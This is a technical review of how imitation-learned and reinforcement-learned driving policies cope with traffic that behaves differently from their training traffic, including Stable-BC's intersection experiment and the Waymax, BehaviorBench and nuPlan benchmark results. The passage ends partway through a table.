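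Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, identify another favourable case. If each expert's strategy is dominant, meaning it is best whatever the others do, a small cloning error guarantees a policy that is hard to exploit, even without full coverage of the states. Going first at an intersection is not dominant, because it is right only if the other driver gives way. Waiting until the crossing lane is clear is closer to dominant, at least for safety, so demonstrations from cautious drivers may transfer better to traffic that never yields. But the learned policy would also wait for drivers who were about to let it through.

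## The intersection experiment with a driver who ignores the autonomous car

One could measure the effect of an unresponsive driver by training a policy among drivers who make room, then replacing them with a driver who doesn't and changing nothing else. Mehta and colleagues included a test of this kind in their simulations of Stable-BC, a version of behaviour cloning that penalises policies whose errors would grow. They mainly wanted to know which training method performs best, so their results are better evidence of how the methods rank than of how much harm the unresponsive driver does.

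### Two simulated humans at a crossing

In the simulation, the ego vehicle's state $x$ is its position in the plane and its action $u$ is a velocity. Since $\dot{x} = u$, the vehicle immediately takes on whatever velocity the policy outputs. It has no heading, steering or momentum. The other car's state $y$ is also just a position.

Two simulated humans provide the demonstrations. One drives the ego vehicle, choosing actions that minimise a cost, with some noise. The other drives the second car using the same cost with the cars' roles swapped, presumably towards its own goal. For each demonstration, the simulator randomly draws the ego vehicle's starting position from a region on the left of the intersection and the other car's from a region at the bottom. Each demonstration yields 20 examples of $(x, y, u)$, and the training sets contain between 2 and 500 demonstrations, or 40 to 10,000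 examples.

Mehta and colleagues then ran each trained policy in three tests and averaged the total cost over 100 trials.

| Test | Other driver's rule | Ego vehicle's starting position |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | $g(x, y)$, as in the demonstrations | Inside the training region |
| Self-centred driver | $h(y)$, which ignores the ego vehicle | Inside the training region |
| New starting positions | $g(x, y)$, as in the demonstrations | Outside the training region |

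The first two tests differ only in the rule the other driver follows, so the second isolates the effect of traffic mismatch. In the third test, the other driver follows the original rule, but the ego vehicle starts from an unfamiliar position.

### What the cost rewards

For one step from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$, with the other car at $y_t$ and the goal at $c$, the cost is

$$\lVert x_{t+1} - c \rVert - \lVert x_t - c \rVert + 0.75\,\big(\lVert x_t - y_t \rVert - \lVert x_{t+1} - y_t \rVert\big)$$

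The first two terms reward progress towards the goal, and the bracket penalises moving closer to the other car. Suppose the ego vehicle moves from $(-5, 0)$ to $(-4, 0)$, its goal is at $(5, 0)$ and the other car is at $(0, -5)$, all in metres. The distance to the goal falls from 10 to 9, which contributes −1. The distance to the other car falls from 7.07 to 6.40, which adds $0.75 \times 0.67 = 0.50$. The demonstrator prefers to move because the step has a total cost of about −0.50, compared with zero for standing still.

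A diagonal step would have an even lower cost. For short steps, the cost falls fastest in the direction $\hat{c} - 0.75\,\hat{y}$, where $\hat{c}$ and $\hat{y}$ are unit vectors from the ego vehicle towards the goal and the other car. In the example, this direction is $(0.47, 0.53)$, about 48° to the left of straight ahead, and a 1 m step that way has a cost of about −0.73. Giving way in these demonstrations probably looks more like drifting aside than braking.

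An arrow of length 0.75 can't cancel an arrow of length 1, so the preferred direction always has a length of at least 0.25 and never points more than about 49° away from the goal. A demonstrator who minimises this cost step by step therefore always has a reason to keep moving until he arrives. With a weight of 1 instead of 0.75, he could get stuck behind a car directly between him and the goal, because the two pulls would cancel. If a cloned policy halts in the middle of the intersection, the halt is its own error, not caution copied from the demonstrator. The policy has probably reached situations outside its data and extrapolated badly, or fitted the noise in a small dataset. Averaging doesn't easily explain the halt, because although squared-error regression tends to output the average of conflicting actions, the average of a swerve to the left and a swerve to the right still points towards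 the goal.

The cost is a poor measure of safety because it does not jump when the cars touch. If a stationary car is at $(0, 0)$ and the ego vehicle drives straight through it from $(-1, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, the cost is $-1 + 0.75 = -0.25$ for the first metre and $-1 - 0.75 = -1.75$ for the second, a total of −2. The 0.75 added as the ego vehicle approaches the other car is subtracted as it leaves, so the total is the same as for two metres of empty road or for a detour around the car with the same start and end. When the other car moves, the amounts no longer cancel exactly, but there is still no jump at contact.

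Both distances in the bracket also use the other car's position at the start of the step, so only the ego vehicle's movement affects the cost. If the ego vehicle stops and a self-centred driver runs into it, the cost of that step is zero.

### Corrective examples and stability penalties

Mehta and colleagues compare four ways of training the policy on these demonstrations: ordinary behaviour cloning, CCIL, Stable-BC, and CCIL combined with Stable-BC.

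*CCIL* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) generates extra training examples without asking the expert for more. It first fits a model that predicts how an action will change the state. Training penalises the model wherever a small change in its input would produce a large change in its prediction, so that it remains usable slightly outside the data. CCIL then takes an expert action, either unchanged or slightly perturbed, and solves for a new earlier state from which that action would lead to a demonstrated state. Each solution becomes an example of how to return to the demonstrations, and behaviour cloning trains on the enlarged dataset.

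For the technique that keeps the expert's action, the error of the model at the invented state is at most

$$\epsilon_m + (K_1 + K_2)\,d$$

where $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error at the demonstrated example, $d$ is the distance from the invented state to the demonstrated one, and $K_1$ and $K_2$ limit how quickly the true and the learned dynamics can vary. With $\epsilon_m = 0.05$ m, both constants at 0.1 and a distance of 2 m, the error is at most 0.45 m.

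At the intersection, the state includes both cars, so the model has to learn how the other driver moves from data in which that driver makes room. CCIL's bound compares the learned model with the dynamics that produced the data. A self-centred driver changes those dynamics, so CCIL's corrective examples can be wrong even though the bound holds. CCIL also discards regions where the dynamics change abruptly. On a real road, a small difference in arrival time can decide who goes first, so CCIL might have to discard some of the most important situations.

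Stable-BC leaves the dataset alone and changes the loss. It uses the matrix $A$, which describes how small errors in the two cars' positions affect each other. If the developer has a model of the other driver, all of $A$ can be computed, and the loss is

$$\sum_{(x,y,u)} \Big[ \lVert u - \pi_\theta(x, y) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\sigma \in \mathrm{eig}(A)} \max(0, \mathrm{Re}\,\sigma) \Big]$$

The second term adds up the positive real parts of the eigenvalues, which correspond to errors that would grow. The designer chooses the weight $\lambda$.

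Without a model of the other driver, only the top row of $A$ is available. At this intersection, its blocks are $A_1 = \nabla_x \pi$, the ego vehicle's feedback on its own error, and $A_2 = \nabla_y \pi$, its sensitivity to the other car. The loss becomes

$$\sum_{(x,y,u)} \Big[ \lVert u - \pi_\theta(x, y) \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert A_2 \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_{\sigma \in \mathrm{eig}(A_1)} \max(0, \mathrm{Re}\,\sigma) \Big]$$

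This version applies to the intersection because Mehta and colleagues treat the human driver's rule as unknown. They describe its guarantee as weaker. With a good model of the driver, small errors in both cars' positions disappear over time, but without one, the ego vehicle's error only stays below a limit if the other car's error does too.

For traffic mismatch, though, the weaker version, which doesn't model the other driver, may be safer. The earlier policy has a feedback of +0.2 and a sensitivity of −0.5, and a patient driver makes up for its faults. The eigenvalues of the full matrix are −0.07 and −0.73, so the loss that uses a model of this driver adds no penalty. The loss without a model adds $0.5\lambda_1 + 0.2\lambda_2$. It penalises the faulty feedback because it doesn't account for the other driver's patience, which is lost when a non-reactive driver replaces the patient one.

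### Stable-BC came out ahead in all three tests

Mehta and colleagues report that Stable-BC outperformed both behaviour cloning and CCIL in every test, including the one with the self-centred driver. Adding CCIL's examples to Stable-BC made almost no difference, so they suggest that data augmentation may be unnecessary with Stable-BC.

The paper plots cost against the number of demonstrations, but its text gives only the ordering of the methods. It doesn't state how much any method's cost rose when the driver stopped responding. Even that increase would need careful interpretation, because the new driver also changes the cost the demonstrator himself could achieve. The plots include an ideal cost, which the ego vehicle would get if it matched the demonstrator's policy exactly. If, for example, behaviour cloning's cost were 3 units above the ideal among responsive drivers and 4 above it with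 the self-centred one, the mismatch would account for about 1 unit, however much the raw cost had changed.

Two example runs accompany the curves. The behaviour-cloned vehicle gets stuck in the middle of the intersection and ends with a cost of −10. The Stable-BC vehicle lets the human pass, crosses after him and ends with −17. It is unclear from the caption which of the three tests these runs come from, so they can't show that the self-centred driver caused the halt. The difference of 7 may also have little to do with safety, because stopping 7 m short of the goal adds 7 to the cost through lost progress alone.

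On their project page, Mehta and colleagues also compare Stable-BC with CQL (conservative Q-learning), a reinforcement-learning method that learns from fixed recordings labelled with rewards. In the intersection environment, Stable-BC needed fewer demonstrations than CQL to match the demonstrator, but CQL may do better when there are many. They attribute this to the rewards, which let CQL improve on a noisy demonstrator instead of copying them. The reward here is presumably the same cost, so a policy that scores better than the demonstrator wouldn't necessarily have fewer collisions.

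The results outside driving also suggest that Stable-BC helps most when data are scarce. In a simulated flight around seven fixed obstacles, with noise added to the quadrotor's actions, Stable-BC reached a high success rate with fewer demonstrations than behaviour cloning needed. It also improved faster than DART, which disturbs the expert during demonstrations to record corrections.

A more realistic test used a robot arm and ten people, who each taught it to hit an air-hockey puck against the far side of the table. With 15, 60 or 120 seconds of data, the Stable-BC arm made significantly more consecutive hits than the behaviour-cloned one. With the combined 1,200 seconds from all ten people, the two performed about equally well, although Stable-BC still moved more smoothly. More data of the same kind was enough here, perhaps because twenty minutes of play includes most of the ways a puck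 can move, whereas twenty minutes of driving among people who always make room would include no examples of a driver who doesn't.

### Where the stability argument runs out

The equations behind Stable-BC give reason to expect that it will stay close to the demonstrations, but that is only part of what a policy should do when the other driver ignores the car.

The penalty on $A_2$ comes from an upper bound on the ego error that shrinks to zero as the sensitivity does. If the sensitivity is zero, nothing the other driver does can move the ego vehicle off its path, so the ego vehicle also never avoids him. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and rely on the imitation term and the weights to strike a balance.

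In the earlier example with both cars at 10 m/s, the ego vehicle had to be 15 m behind its demonstrated position after 3.5 seconds to pass behind a driver who held his speed. With a feedback of −1 per second and a sensitivity of 0.5 in size, it was only 3.6 m behind. The lag is proportional to the sensitivity, so 15 m would take a sensitivity of about 2.1. The penalty pushes the policy the other way. (These are linear equations stretched well beyond small errors, so the direction matters more than the number.)

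How much sensitivity survives the penalty depends on how varied the other driver was. Suppose the demonstrator slows by 0.5 m/s for every metre that the other car is ahead, and write $s$ for the mean square of that deviation in the data. The fitted sensitivity $\beta$ minimises

$$s\,(\beta - 0.5)^2 + \lambda_1 \beta$$

which gives $\beta = 0.5 - \lambda_1 / 2s$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda_1 = 0.4$, the sensitivity is 0.3 if $s$ is 1 m² and zero if $s$ is 0.25 m². The same weight that only dampens the response to a driver who varied a lot can remove the response to one who always did much the same thing.

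Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object to sensitivity penalties on similar grounds in *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*. One of them, Dylan Losey, also worked on Stable-BC. The usual penalties shrink a policy's response to relevant and irrelevant changes alike, and in the group's simulations they often did worse than plain behaviour cloning. The objection is to penalties on all of the policy's inputs, whereas Stable-BC shrinks only the response to the environment, though at an intersection the environment is the other car.

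Christie and colleagues' alternative, InneR, trains the policy to ignore the same changes in nearby situations. It groups situations where the policy responds to similar changes, averages the squared sensitivities in each group into a matrix, and penalises only the smallest eigenvalues of that matrix. With four position coordinates as inputs and two velocity components as outputs, it would penalise two eigenvalues and leave the policy free to respond strongly in the other two directions. On a real robot arm, InneR raised a policy's average success rate over three manipulation tasks from 18% to 57% without extra data. It seems unlikely to be enough against a self-centred driver, because if the demonstrations never required a strong response to the other car, InneR could train the policy to ignore him consistently.

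The eigenvalue penalty has a different weakness. It is zero whenever the feedback is zero or negative, so feedbacks of 0 and −1 incur the same penalty. If the other car stays 4 m ahead of its demonstrated position and the sensitivity is 0.5, after 3 seconds the ego vehicle is 6 m behind its own demonstrated position with a feedback of 0 and 1.9 m behind with a feedback of −1.

Requiring more negative feedback wouldn't work, because this policy's only inputs are positions. With a feedback of −1 along the road and no sensitivity to the other car, the ego vehicle loses 1 m/s for every metre it advances. If it starts at 10 m/s, it never travels more than 10 m. Mehta and colleagues warn that a stable policy may come to rest like this instead of finishing the task. To keep a steady speed with a feedback of −1, as in the scalar examples, a policy would need another input that changes as it drives,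 such as a clock.

Stable-BC also checks slopes only at the recorded examples, and it discourages instability without ruling it out. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) proves a stronger kind of result for a learned steering controller. The controlled system returns to its reference state if some energy-like quantity must fall at every step, for every response the network's activation functions allow. But a driver who ignores the autonomous car would be an outside disturbance to such a system, and returning to the reference state might be the wrong response.

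### The published bound is loosest for good policies

Without a model of the other driver, Stable-BC's guarantee depends on the general bound on the ego error that Mehta and colleagues derive. In the earlier example, where the policy has a feedback of −1, this bound is about 38 m after 3 seconds, while the true lag is 1.9 m. After 10 seconds, the bound is 44 km and the true lag is 2 m. The bound is so much larger because the last step of the derivation keeps only the size of the feedback, not its sign.

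The bound is valid, but it becomes looser as the policy improves. With a feedback of −2, the true lag after 3 seconds falls to 1.0 m, while the published bound rises to about 400 m. The bound still supports reducing sensitivity, since it is proportional to $\lVert A_2 \rVert$, but the argument for stable feedback has to use the previous line of the derivation, which keeps the feedback's sign.

The final formula also omits the ego vehicle's initial error because stable feedback makes it fade. In the test with new starting positions, that error is the only disturbance. With a feedback of −1, a 5 m offset shrinks to 1.8 m after one second and 0.25 m after three, so omitting it matters mainly at the beginning.

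For the self-centred driver, the weakest assumption is that the other car stays within some fixed distance of its demonstrated position. Mehta and colleagues justify this by supposing that the test environment resembles the training environments, but the second test changes that. The cost formula gives a rough estimate of how quickly the distance grows. If the other driver starts at $(0, -5)$ with a goal at $(0, 5)$ and the ego vehicle is at $(-5, 0)$, a cost-minimising driver veers about 48° to the right. A self-centred driver who heads straight for the goal at the same speed separates from the cost-minimising driver by about 0.8 m for every metre they each drive. This separation is the forcing term, and it acts from the first step.

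The simulated crossing is short, so the discrepancy is always bounded, but the bound may be as wide as the intersection, in which case the guarantee permits almost any behaviour. The guarantee therefore doesn't explain Stable-BC's better result with the self-centred driver, which is an empirical finding. Stable-BC may have stalled less often. The random starting positions probably also produced some demonstrations in which the ego vehicle passed behind the other car, and a policy drawn towards nearby demonstrations could have followed those.

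### What the simulation leaves out

Mehta and colleagues report no collision rate or smallest distance between the cars for the driving simulation, and the cost is not a substitute for either. A developer could compute both from the same runs to see whether Stable-BC's advantage came from avoiding the other car or from reaching the goal.

The simulated cars also have no momentum. A real car at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 2 seconds and 10 m to stop, but a simulated one can stop in a single step. A policy that responds late to a driver who isn't yielding can therefore still avoid a collision in this simulation when it might not on the road. The cars can also move directly sideways, which probably makes avoidance easier than it is in a lane. The quadrotor simulation has more realistic motion, but its obstacles don't move.

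No real person drove either car. Both simulated humans follow the same cost function, which makes the training traffic unusually uniform, and the self-centred driver represents only one kind of non-reactive behaviour. It is also unclear how much the results depend on chance in training. The error bands show variation over 100 trials, but the description of the driving test doesn't include the number of trained networks those trials cover. For the quadrotor, by contrast, Mehta and colleagues trained the whole system ten times and flew each version 100 times.

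### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

The simulation code is public, but no independent group seems to have published a repeat of the self-centred-driver test. The closest successor is Lyapunov-BC by Wei, Arvin and Hu (2026), which adds stability constraints to behaviour cloning and penalises the network's parameters. They tested it at simulated intersections with neighbouring cars that behaved adversarially or in ways absent from the training data, and report that it "significantly" outperformed some other imitation-learning methods.

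This supports the idea that stability helps when other drivers change. However, the advantages Wei and colleagues list are more accurate trajectory tracking, smoother control and robustness to the neighbours' behaviour, and their theorem concerns tracking error. An ego vehicle that tracks its trajectory perfectly will still hit a car that crosses its path, unless something changes the trajectory first.

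*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) also uses a multi-agent intersection task, with both human and synthetic demonstrations. Its simulations vary the quality and amount of the demonstrations and a setting of the learning method. They are therefore much more informative about how well a policy learns from imperfect demonstrations than about what happens when the other driver changes.

The theoretical analysis in *Action Chunking and Data Augmentation Yield Exponential Improvements for Imitation Learning* identifies stability as the key mechanism by which two common practices avoid exponentially compounding errors: exploratory data collection around the expert's demonstrations, and action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions and executes it without using new observations. Chunking has a drawback at an intersection, because the ego vehicle is itself a non-reactive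 driver during each chunk. If a chunk lasts one second, a car approaching at 10 m/s covers 10 m before the policy can respond to it.

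## What happened when trained planners met different traffic

The crossing experiment replaced one driver and kept the rest of the scene the same. Larger benchmarks replace all the traffic, which is more realistic but makes causes harder to separate. They cover both imitation policies and reinforcement-learning policies. A reinforcement-learning policy learns by driving in simulation and adjusting its behaviour to earn more reward, so its training already includes the consequences of its own mistakes. If it does worse in new traffic, the traffic is a more likely cause than compounding error, whereas either could explain a worse result from an imitation policy.

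### Training with cars that brake, testing against recordings

*Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) describes DQN policies trained in the simulator of the same name, where each scene begins with one second of a real recording and then runs for another eight. DQN (deep Q-network) is a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the long-term reward of each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The reward here consisted only of −1 for each time step in a collision and −1 for each step off the road. The researchers trained one policy among replayed cars and another among cars that kept to their recorded paths but set their speed with IDM, so they braked for an ego vehicle in front of them. They then ran both policies in both kinds of traffic.

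| Training traffic | Test traffic | Runs with a collision (%) | Runs leaving the road (%) | Distance relative to the human driver (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Replay | 8.67 ± 0.97 | 5.16 ± 1.00 | 194 |
| Replay | IDM | 4.91 ± 0.70 | 4.31 ± 1.09 | 215 |
| IDM | Replay | 25.15 ± 0.76 | 4.91 ± 0.41 | 163 |
| IDM | IDM | 6.50 ± 0.31 | 3.74 ± 0.90 | 178 |

The policy trained with IDM cars collided in a quarter of its runs against replayed cars. This is 3.9 times its rate against IDM cars, although the paper's text says "over 4x".

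Both policies collided more often in replay than in IDM traffic. Replayed cars don't brake for an ego vehicle in their way, and Waymax counts any overlap between two vehicles as a collision, whoever caused it. The replay-trained policy's collision rate was 3.8 percentage points higher in replay, which is a rough measure of this effect. The IDM-trained policy's rate was 18.7 points higher. The gap of about 15 points between these two increases is the best estimate here of how much training with cars that brake added to the policy's collisions in replay. The IDM-trained policy left the road only slightly more often in replay, so its difficulty there was mainly with other cars.

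Fu and colleagues believe that the policy exploited the IDM cars, since training among cars that stop for it does little to teach a policy to avoid them. They didn't test this explanation directly, but the other results fit it. In IDM traffic, the policy trained in replay had fewer collisions than the policy trained with IDM cars.

The 25% collision rate comes from a crude baseline. The reward has no term for speed, and the policies drove 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the human driver did in the same time. Fu and colleagues introduce the experiment as a test of "an imitation agent", but all four rows are results for DQN policies rather than imitation policies. Their behaviour-cloned policies drove only among IDM cars, where the best of them collided in 4.6% of runs, so the experiment doesn't measure how a cloned policy copes when the other cars don't react to it.

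### A policy that trained only with copies of itself

A policy can also learn to depend on other cars responding in one particular way. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained a policy by self-play, in which one network drives every car in the scene and learns from all of them. Training used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and ran for 100 billion steps, summed across all cars. They then tested the policy in several kinds of traffic in their new benchmark, BehaviorBench.

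A run in BehaviorBench scores zero unless the ego vehicle reaches its goal without leaving the road or causing a collision. A successful run scores up to 100, with 50% of the weight on alignment with the lane, 30% on keeping to its centre and 20% on comfort. These scores are not comparable with nuPlan's. The table below covers 1,000 scenes that the researchers chose because the recorded cars interacted a lot, for example by crossing each other's paths.

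SMART, one of the other planners, is a network trained by behaviour cloning on recorded traffic. It predicts each car's next half-second of movement from a fixed set of short motions, much as a language model predicts the next word, and it can act as the planner or as the surrounding traffic. PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner by Dauner and colleagues that assumes other cars keep their current velocity. The cautious traffic consists of self-play drivers whose reward favours low speeds and heavily penalises collisions.

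| Planner | Type | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Replay | Cautious traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play PPO | Reinforcement learning | 59.5 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 38.8 | 44.3 |
| SMART | Imitation | 33.3 | 27.7 | 36.2 | 37.7 | 21.5 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 29.1 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 20.6 | 16.5 |
| IDM | Rules | 20.5 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 12.1 | 12.4 |

The self-play policy scored 59.5 when the other cars were driven by the same kind of policy and 38.8 against replayed cars. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the whole 20.7-point loss, because the two rule-based planners, PDM-Closed and the IDM planner, also lost more than 8 points each and never trained in any traffic. As a share of the original score, the self-play policy lost 35%, PDM-Closed 29% and the IDM planner 41%. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, the losses were 17%, 15% and 14%, respectively. Most of the loss may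 therefore reflect how hard replay is for any planner.

The scoring rules probably contribute. A run ends at the first collision, so an ego vehicle that a replayed car hits from behind never reaches its goal and scores zero, even though the collision doesn't count as its fault. BehaviorBench also has no traffic lights or stop signs, but the recorded drivers had to obey the real ones, so a replayed car may enter a junction on a green light that the planner cannot detect.

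At-fault collisions give better evidence of overfitting. At every stage of training, the self-play policy's at-fault collision rate was close to zero among copies of itself. Among IDM cars, the rate was about ten times as high and did not fall steadily with more training. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane-keeping, widened the gap. Since IDM cars also react to the ego vehicle, the policy must have relied on the specific way its copies react. Its at-fault rate was highest against replayed cars, which don't react.

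Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, also train all the cars together. They argue that a policy may become risky or too cautious if its training treats other drivers as just part of the environment. They report that in forced highway merges, their policy did better than single-agent reinforcement learning and recorded human drivers on some measures of safety, energy use and comfort. But merging is a different problem from crossing an intersection, and BehaviorBench's self-play policy shows that training all the cars together does not by itself prepare a policy for unfamiliar drivers.

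### An IDM-trained policy that did not get worse in replay

A policy trained with IDM cars does not always fail in replay. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) present a reinforcement-learning planner of the same name. They reward it at each step for the share of the route completed in that step, reduce the reward for violations such as speeding, and end the episode after a collision. For nuPlan, they added a small bonus for each moment without a serious mistake and trained the planner for 500 million simulation steps.

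*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that CaRL trained with IDM cars. Yet in Jaeger and colleagues' tests, it scored almost the same among IDM cars (90.6) as in replay (91.3). The collision part of the score was also close, at 97.1 and 97.4 out of 100.

Several differences could explain why CaRL avoided the DQN policy's problem. CaRL earns reward only by making progress, and it loses all future reward if it collides. nuPlan penalises only collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault, whereas Waymax counts all collisions. The test scenes may also be easier. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that a planner can nearly solve Val14, the set of nuPlan scenarios used here, by following its lane and checking for collisions. No experiment separates these explanations, so it is unclear when training with IDM cars makes a policy dependent on them.

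### From recordings to reactive traffic

Imitation planners on nuPlan usually face the opposite change. They learn from recordings of human driving, so replay is the test traffic closest to their training data. The recordings don't show how other drivers would have responded if the human driver had made a different choice.

Hagedorn and colleagues compared 13 planners and the recorded human path in three kinds of traffic on Val14. They ran the IDM and SMART tests themselves and took the replay scores from earlier papers. Their version of SMART, trained on nuPlan recordings, controls all the surrounding vehicles. Every half-second, it assigns each one its most probable next movement based on the current scene, including the ego vehicle.

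| Planner | Type | Replay | IDM traffic | SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | Recording | 94 | 80 | 76 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 85 | 77 | 72 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 90 | 83 | 78 |
| PlanCNN | Imitation | 73 | 70 | 65 |
| GC-PGP | Imitation | 59 | 56 | 50 |
| Urban Driver | Imitation | 53 | 51 | 43 |
| PDM-Open | Imitation | 50 | 55 | 53 |
| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 93 | 87 | 84 |
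| PDM-Hybrid | Imitation and rules | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| GameFormer | Imitation and rules | 81 | 82 | 78 |
| DTPP | Imitation and rules | 64 | 64 | 62 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| IDM planner | Rules | 76 | 77 | 77 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 94 | 93 | 90 |

Five of the six pure imitation planners scored lower among IDM cars than in replay, and the average change for all six was −3 points. The two rule-based planners kept the same score or gained a point. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, the strongest of the imitation planners, lost 8 and 7 points. Replay scores are also least useful for predicting how these two will do in other traffic.

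Part of the drop comes from the traffic model. In the first row of the table, the ego vehicle follows the path the human drove, and its score still falls from 94 to 80. When IDM controls the other cars, they may not be where they were during the human's drive, so a path that was safe in reality can lead to a collision.

These 14 points can't simply be subtracted from every planner's loss, because the same change of traffic can help a planner whose path didn't fit the recording. PDM-Open, the small network from Dauner and colleagues, receives no information about other cars, so like the recorded path it drives the same way whatever they do. Yet it scored 5 points higher among IDM cars than in replay. A likely reason is that its path was already unsafe in replay. It often strays from the human's path, and IDM cars sometimes brake for it where replayed cars don't.

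The further change from IDM to SMART cars lowered the imitation planners' scores by 5.2 points on average, compared with 3.3 for the hybrids, 2 for the rule-based planners and 3 for CaRL. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic inflates planners' scores because it is passive and leaves large gaps. However, the human path, which is fixed, also lost 4 points, so most of the imitation planners' loss occurs even with a path that doesn't respond to traffic.

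### Lost progress and new collisions

A lower score can mean that the ego vehicle collides more often or that it gets stuck. Jaeger and colleagues report the two separately for Val14. In the table below, the first figure of each pair is for replay and the second is for IDM traffic. Higher is better for every figure.

| Planner | Type | Score | Collision part | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
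| Recorded human path | Recording | 93.5 → 80.3 | 98.8 → 85.6 | 99.0 → 99.0 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.6 → 76.1 | 94.2 → 95.2 | 90.7 → 77.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.6 → 82.7 | 95.9 → 93.1 | 94.2 → 85.9 |
| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 92.6 → 89.7 | 97.9 → 97.1 | 93.0 → 86.1 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 → 92.1 | 98.1 → 97.9 | 92.1 → 90.3 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 → 90.6 | 97.4 → 97.1 | 94.4 → 91.3 |

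Among IDM cars, the human path and PlanTF lost points for different reasons. The human path doesn't respond to other cars, so it completed the same share of the route but collided more often. PlanTF had slightly fewer collisions, but the share of the route it completed fell from about 91% to 77%. Diffusion Planner also completed less of the route, and it collided somewhat more often.

PDM-Closed and CaRL still completed 90% or more of the route in the same traffic, so PlanTF seems to have missed opportunities to move rather than been blocked by IDM cars. Jaeger and colleagues attribute the drop to difficulty adapting from recorded traffic to IDM traffic. A planner could also have learned to treat being still as a reason to stay still, as in the causal misidentification that de Haan and colleagues describe, but whether this happened can't be determined from the scores.

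The IDM-trained DQN policy in Waymax collided more when the other cars stopped responding, while PlanTF mostly became slower when it moved from recorded traffic to IDM cars. Unfamiliar traffic caused both changes, but the difference matters a great deal for safety, because an ego vehicle that waits too long at a junction is usually less dangerous than one that relies on other cars to brake.

### Turns and intersections

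Hagedorn and colleagues also break down the change from IDM to SMART traffic by scenario type. Each figure below is the score with SMART cars minus the score with IDM cars, so a positive number means the planner did better with SMART cars.

| Planner | Type | Starting a left turn | Starting a right turn | Crossing an intersection | Following a lead car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Imitation | +7.5 | +11.7 | +0.4 | −34.6 |
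| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | −1.5 | +7.6 | +0.5 | −8.0 |
| PlanCNN | Imitation | −5.2 | +6.1 | −3.5 | −11.6 |
| GC-PGP | Imitation | −2.4 | +1.0 | +1.6 | −21.5 |
| Urban Driver | Imitation | +1.6 | −4.2 | +8.0 | −22.9 |
| PDM-Open | Imitation | +1.2 | −1.0 | −2.4 | 0.0 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | −5.5 | −0.4 | −2.6 | −14.1 |
| IDM planner | Rules | +7.7 | +3.1 | +7.2 | +5.0 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | −4.7 | −7.8 | −1.6 | −8.2 |

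The six imitation planners did better at intersections on average, gaining 0.2 points when starting a left turn, 3.5 when starting a right turn and 0.8 when going straight across. Their overall loss came from other scenarios, such as following a lead car, where they lost 16 points even though the task is supposed to be easy. Hagedorn and colleagues attribute the better results at turns to the SMART traffic, which, unlike IDM traffic, takes all nearby cars into account and can make room for one that is turning.

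CaRL lost points in all three intersection columns. We would expect this if it had learned to rely on IDM cars, but PDM-Closed, which learned nothing from traffic, also lost points in all three. The scores are also noisy. Val14 has at most 100 scenarios of each type, so a single run that falls from full marks to zero changes the average for its type by at least a point. The imitation planners' average change on left turns is therefore practically zero.

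A harder test provides similarly weak evidence about CaRL, with even less data. In ten scenes that required a lane change in dense traffic, CaRL's score fell from 66 with IDM cars to 29 with SMART cars. Hagedorn and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that CaRL depends on its training traffic. However, CaRL gained 11 points from the same change in ten medium-density scenes, and several planners that never trained with IDM cars lost as much as CaRL or more in dense traffic.

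### A cloned planner among cautious drivers

The SMART planner in BehaviorBench is the clearest case of an imitation policy meeting drivers who behave differently from those in its training data. Its score fell by 43%, from 37.7 against replayed cars to 21.5 against cautious ones.

The other planners' results make it unlikely that cautious traffic is harder than replay in general. Between the same two tests, the self-play policy gained 5.5 points, the IDM planner stayed about level and PDM-Closed lost 4. On the randomly chosen scenes, SMART lost 7 points while the other three gained between 1 and 4. SMART's drop is stronger evidence of traffic mismatch than the self-play policy's fall in replay, because the comparison planners' scores changed much less or rose.

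SMART scored 36.2 among copies of itself and 34.9 among aggressive self-play drivers. Both kinds of traffic react, so reactivity doesn't explain its loss either. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, its collision rate was markedly higher against cautious drivers, IDM cars and a mixture of driving styles, which suggests that it had learned to judge yielding drivers poorly. People in the recordings usually go when they have room, so a car that hesitates instead may create a situation that SMART's training data hardly cover, though the collision rates don't show which manoeuvres went wrong.

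A policy trained on ordinary human driving could therefore have trouble at an intersection with a driver who gives way too readily, as well as with one who never does. If both cars wait, they can then start at the same moment. But none of the BehaviorBench results are for intersections alone, and its junctions have no traffic lights or stop signs, which normally help settle who goes first.

### Why learned traffic raises scores in one benchmark and lowers them in another

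In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) also replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with learned ones, but most of the imitation planners they tested did better. The choice of scenarios could explain part of the disagreement with Hagedorn and colleagues, whose main results are for Val14, while one of the two sets in nuPlan-R is a random selection. But both groups also used Test14-hard, a set of scenarios in which PDM-Closed had done badly, and their results disagree on that set too.

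| Planner | Type | IDM traffic, Peng and colleagues | Diffusion traffic | IDM traffic, Hagedorn and colleagues | SMART traffic |
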